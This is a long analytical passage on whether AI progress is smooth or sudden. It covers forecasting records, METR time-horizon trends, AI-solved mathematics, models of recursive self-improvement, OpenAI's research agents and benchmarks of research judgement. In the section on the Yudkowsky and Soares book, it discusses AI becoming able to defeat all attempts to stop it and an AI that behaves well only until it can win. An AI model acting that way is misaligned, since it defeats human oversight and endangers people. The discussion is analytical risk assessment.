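The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in its 2022 tournament, which included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, as well as experts in AI and other fields. Four of the questions that had come due by mid-2025 concerned AI: MATH, MMLU, a reading test and the Olympiad gold. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For the gold alone, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, so on that question the experts almost matched Christiano and the superforecasters did much worse than either.

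If the forecasters were wrong to expect continuity, AI should have skipped the levels between the old score and the new one. If they only assumed too slow a trend, AI should have passed through those levels sooner than they expected. The Olympiad results fit the second case well, and Minerva fits it tolerably if its smaller versions count as intermediate steps. Superforecasters in particular weren't relying on a theory of smooth takeoff, and appear simply to have expected too little progress.

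### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon, which one of the company researchers in the 2025 interviews relied on, gives a longer record of the pace. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation in three steps. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then estimate how an AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and read off the time at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

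P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An AI with a horizon of ten hours may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, because the horizon does not measure how long the AI works. It also does not imply that the AI is dependable on such tasks. If β is 0.8, an AI with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours succeeds four times out of five only on tasks of up to about five hours.

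In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table compares their figure with earlier estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025).

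| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The doubling time has fallen by almost half, apparently in stages. But people who expect a leap can also predict it too early. Greenblatt thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were spending much more on reinforcement learning. Horizons did not reach that length by then, and he saw no very large jumps that year.

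Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That looks more like a switch to a steeper trend than a gradual change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) reached a similar view of 2026 after redrawing a METR graph of Anthropic's models. dprkay found that a jump with the first Claude Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched the points quite well, though with so few models on the graph, several different lines would fit.

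Forecasters who expected smooth progress still needed the right growth rate. In March 2025, someone who extended the seven-month doubling time would have forecast about seven hours for November 2026, and someone who used a four-month doubling time would have forecast 32 hours. Only the first forecast would have been badly wrong.

Ajeya Cotra's experience shows how hard it is to choose the slope, even for someone close to the data. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and thought a result outside the range of 15 to 40 hours fairly unlikely. By March she was working at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66. She now guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone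 could still measure it. METR's November figure was 27 hours, which is closer to her first forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but she seems to have overreacted to one noisy result. *METR Time Horizons*, which had also put growth at about tenfold a year, expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's latest doubling time does not show that slowdown yet.

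The measure's weaknesses affect the horizons more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled testers, their times understate how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert, and the trend could change.

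The curve's shape also depends on the choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved steadily would pass quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down. The leading models had left that range by March 2025, but their horizons have grown faster since. The acceleration therefore seems real, and the usual chart may even understate it.

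Results from everyday work are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's trend, with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' tasks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. If it stayed at 33-fold, everyday work would follow the same curve about 18 months later, at the current pace of growth. Forecasters who extended benchmark trends may therefore have overestimated how much work AI would do, even though they underestimated the next benchmark scores.

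### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics is the strongest example of an abrupt change. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The size of this jump in years depends on which pace counts as normal. At the record pace of four a year, 32 problems would take eight years. At the average pace since 1992, less than one a year, they would take more than 34 years. AI Impacts called jumps of over ten years rare, so the same half-year is an unusually good run by the record pace and a major discontinuity by the average. The average is the fairer baseline, because nobody expected every year to equal the record.

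Some of the abruptness comes from companies attempting many problems at once and releasing the results together. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 per cent of these were complete solutions, and most of the rest settled special cases. The company had put about 4,000 problems to its model, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 for each result. A mathematician may attempt a handful of such problems in a career. With thousands of attempts, even a success rate of 6 per cent produces some 230 complete solutions. That rate may have risen steadily inside the company, but, as with AlphaGo, outsiders could not see it.

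A second cause would operate even if everybody published at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the rate of progress is the same. Counting solved problems can also make steady progress look sudden. This could happen if an AI's ability quadrupled about every seven months and the difficulty of 100 problems, measured on the same logarithmic scale as ability, followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one quadrupling.

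| Months | Ability | Problems within reach | Newly within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 22 | 64 | 84 | 34 |
| 29 | 256 | 98 | 14 |

Before month 0, observers would see almost no success for years. AI would then solve two-thirds of the problems within about 14 months, although the second column grows at a constant rate. If the difficulties were spread twice as widely, the same rise would take twice as long. A forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly would still need to know how the difficulties cluster, and nobody had measured that for famous conjectures before AI began to prove them.

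Shah expected gradual progress, but he suggested in 2019 that the number of tasks on which AI beats people could jump like this. The mathematical results fit his reasoning because they came from most broad areas of mathematics and do not depend on a single technique, such as searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

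Outside mathematics and programming, the lump that Shah described has not clearly arrived. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's tests of tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But two ratings are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. Forecasters may therefore have no curve from which to predict a lump in these tasks.

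## Does past smoothness tell us about AI that does AI research?

People did almost all of the research behind the trends of the past decade. They chose the experiments, wrote the code and decided which results to believe. Companies now hand a growing share of this work to AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, each gain brings the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. It is therefore unclear how much smooth progress from research done by people tells us about progress when AI does more of the research.

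### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose AI's ability on some measure doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + … = 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months.

| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 5th | 1.6 | 13.4 | 32 |
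| 10th | 0.5 | 17.9 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 0.06 (about two days) | 19.8 | about 1 million |

Progress here is continuous throughout, because ability passes through every level between 1 and a million. The outcome is still explosive.

No real quantity can double forever, so the pattern must fail before month 20. How far it gets before then depends on the 80 per cent figure. We can get that figure by assuming that AI with twice the ability does twice as much research in a month, while each doubling takes 1.6 times as much research as the last because the easier ideas have run out. Each doubling then takes 1.6/2, or 80 per cent, as long as the last. The crucial assumption is that AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of research.

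The explosion disappears if diminishing returns are stronger. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every doubling lasts four months and growth is an ordinary exponential. If it takes 2.5 times as much, each doubling lasts 25 per cent longer than the one before, and only three are completed in the first 20 months.

Limited computing power can set a minimum time for each doubling of ability, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and thinking faster does not make the chips faster. Suppose experiments take up one of the first four months and cannot be shortened, while the other three months shrink by a fifth with each doubling. The first three doublings then take 4, 3.4 and 2.9 months, and no later doubling takes less than one. The first seven take about 19 months and raise ability 128-fold. Ability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but once it doubles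 nearly every month, it would still grow thousands of times over in a year.

The record of human-run research helps somewhat in estimating how quickly research gets harder, but it contains almost no evidence about how much research a better AI adds, because until recently AI added very little.

Extrapolation can also work well for a while and then fail. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and judged that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk of the kinds it was studying. It added that it could not rule out a significant break in those trends. In the example above, a six-month extrapolation made at the start would forecast a 2.8-fold rise, close to the true threefold rise. A six-month extrapolation made in month 12, using the length of the last full doubling, would forecast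 a roughly eightfold rise by month 18, while the true rise would be about 74-fold.

### One task at a time

The main reason to expect progress to speed up without a sudden jump is that AI takes over research piece by piece. People keep doing whatever AI cannot yet do, and their part of the work limits the pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work and AI does its share in almost no time. Automating half the work cuts the project to 50 days, and automating 80 per cent cuts it to 20.

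This is less reassuring when automation is nearly complete. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automated cuts the project from ten days to one. If automation rose by ten percentage points a year, research would take five years to become twice as fast, but its speed would double in the ninth year alone. Once automation was complete, a year later, only the speed of the AI and the supply of chips would limit research. Steady automation can therefore speed up research gradually for years and then very sharply.

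AI's role also changes as it becomes more capable. As a tool, it saves time for researchers a company has already hired. Once it can do a researcher's whole job, the company can add researchers by running more copies, so research effort no longer depends on hiring.

People who expect a break from the past trend can argue that the trend depended on human researchers. Suppose each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the last, and companies double their research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips. Ability then doubles every year and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But the line's slope depends on how fast companies hired and spent, so extending it makes little sense once AI supplies the effort. Google DeepMind's continuity assumption avoids this problem because it concerns progress relative to effort, and it could hold even if ability over time departed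 from its past trend.

Davidson's estimate of about three years comes from a report for Open Philanthropy. The report's model combines partial automation with diminishing returns, and measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so a method that needs half the computing power doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, though anything from ten to 100 million times seemed plausible. How long that increase would take depends heavily on how much AI helps to bring it about.

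| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| More realistic bottlenecks, no help from AI | 12 |
| The same, with AI automating more and more tasks | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of assumptions | 3 |

In Davidson's model, automation more than halves the time without any jump. But he assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, so the model can't be evidence that they will. It shows how fast a continuous takeoff could be. Davidson's own estimates allowed for kinds of discontinuity that the model leaves out, and he put about a 10% chance on a takeoff of under four months. In the model, there was a 10% chance of a takeoff of under about ten months.

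### Does the case for catastrophe need a jump?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One step in the argument is that engineers get only one real attempt. They can test their control methods on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

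Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, objected that this step relies on a sudden leap in ability that the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, each new system resembles one that people have already studied, so what they learned should mostly carry over. Scott Alexander, in a review on Astral Codex Ten, had a related complaint about the book's fictional scenario, in which a new technique abruptly makes one AI much more capable. He called the technique an extra assumption that moved the story away from many AIs improving over several years.

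Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. Even if ability rises smoothly, he argued, AI at some point becomes able to defeat every attempt to stop it, and nobody can safely rehearse that situation beforehand.

Harms is right about the threshold, but Collier's point about learning still matters, because the value of weaker systems depends on how long people have to study them. In the example of shrinking doublings, if AI becomes dangerous at the end of the first doubling, an AI half as capable exists four months earlier, but if it becomes dangerous at the end of the twentieth, the gap is only about two days. The book's argument can therefore hold without a discontinuity if takeoff is fast enough. If takeoff lasts many years, Yudkowsky and Soares need some other reason why lessons from weaker systems would fail, such as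 the possibility that an AI behaves well only until it can win.

### Inside the companies and outside them

Progress can also be continuous for the people building AI and abrupt for everyone else. In April 2025, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed this possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan argued that AI often has to learn from its failures inside real organisations, which takes time and requires people willing to tolerate them. He expected the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies.

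Ajeya Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up AI research. For instance, they might not bother to build a good personal assistant if it would be much easier to build after a burst of progress. The public would then see few intermediate products before very capable AI arrived. Some of the company researchers interviewed in 2025 expected a series of small steps. In Cotra's scenario, they could see those small steps inside their companies while the public saw a jump.

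The two were partly talking about different events. Narayanan was thinking of how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, where cautious professions such as medicine slow it down. Cotra was thinking of the first place where it might have explosive consequences. Those consequences could come from illegal uses, which regulations restrain much less.

Cotra asked why Narayanan expected progress to be continuous enough to give warning. Narayanan thought it would be continuous by default, but also that people could make it so by choosing the right research and measurements. He added that without continuity, governments would be in a very bad position, because they would have to prepare at great expense for something nobody could see coming. This last point is a good reason to want continuity, but it does not make continuity more likely.

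Narayanan also said his views would change substantially if companies quickly gave AI broad authority, as Cotra had described, with systems working at the level of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving significant sums of money. Reliable experiments showing that AI could learn a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory would also count against his speed limit.

### What OpenAI's agents do

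OpenAI has since published some of the information that Cotra wanted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful.

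The agents still looked more like tools than additional researchers. Very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The agents had far less authority than Cotra described, although OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

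A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These are large gains for seven months, but the agents could already do some of these tasks alone in March and still could not do most of them alone in October. Two dates are too few to show whether the pace is changing.

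OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents always complete 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grows from a quarter to three-quarters, the overall success rate rises from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent without any improvement in the agents. But the figures probably understate how much the agents improved, because the September report found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

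Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a project consisted equally of the two, and failed attempts took no time, the agents would make it about 2.1 times as fast. Even if they succeeded at every monitoring task, it would be only about 2.7 times as fast. This supports the task-by-task view, and OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become important bottlenecks, with computing power another limit.

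The figures are also far behind some well-known forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, describes automated research leading to superintelligence within a few years. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, the scenario predicted AI would by now manage tasks 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice.

### Choosing experiments

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and carried it out. The test used eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a limit of 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt at each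 became the standard.

The main measure compares how much computing power the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. Until December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months (about 1.8-fold a year). Since then, it has doubled every three months (16-fold a year).

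That is a clear break in the trend. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break when they measured the quality of the final results without accounting for the computing power used. Final scores relative to the expert's had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert's score reaches 0.9 after ten hours and 1 after 40. A model whose score is always a ninth higher reaches 1 after ten hours, so it has a compute multiplier of 4, although its final result is only 11 per cent better. A modest, steady improvement in quality can therefore appear as a large and growing saving in computing power, which may explain part of the break.

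The saving would still matter for recursive self-improvement. If a shortage of chips holds research back, choosing experiments twice as well helps as much as running them on chips twice as fast. In the earlier example, the month of experiments that could not be shortened would start to shrink. The final scores are more relevant to whether AI will find things that people cannot, and they show no acceleration.

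Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI label 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and none had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so this does not show that the models are less original than people. It does mean the trend comes from combining and adjusting known ideas, so the trend may slow if further progress requires new ones.

The problems were also unusually easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers fell by roughly half. Four problems were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

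TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and models seem weaker at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was taking, but much worse at finding the specific approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so an AI with better judgement than people would also lose marks when it disagreed with them.

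Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. The probability that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rose from 51 to 88 per cent. This is the same condition as in the example of shrinking doublings. They call the result a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments, and that results obtained on one chip also hold for the largest training runs.

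In a second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whether progress sustains itself depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself over most of the range they consider plausible for one key quantity, the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range. It does not happen at all if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

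### Has the feedback already begun?

AI progress has sped up since 2024, and some people attribute part of this to AI's help with research. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist questioned that explanation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but nobody gave that explanation for the first, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Each company's pace doubled only once, so the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before.

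dprkay attributed part of the steeper slope after the first Mythos model to Anthropic's internal use of that model. But dprkay expected this before looking at the graph, and METR could not publish most of the underlying data.

Over time, the two explanations should lead to different curves, because a new training method makes the slope steeper once, while recursive self-improvement should keep making it steeper, even at a company that adopted the method long ago. A single change in slope per company fits nostalgebraist's explanation better, but the early stages of a feedback loop would be hard to detect. In the example of shrinking doublings, the second doubling is only about three and a half weeks shorter than the first. TasteVal's 95 per cent range for the current doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, far too wide to reveal such a difference. The acceleration would be obvious by the time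 ability was doubling every month, but by then 15 of the example's 20 months would have passed.
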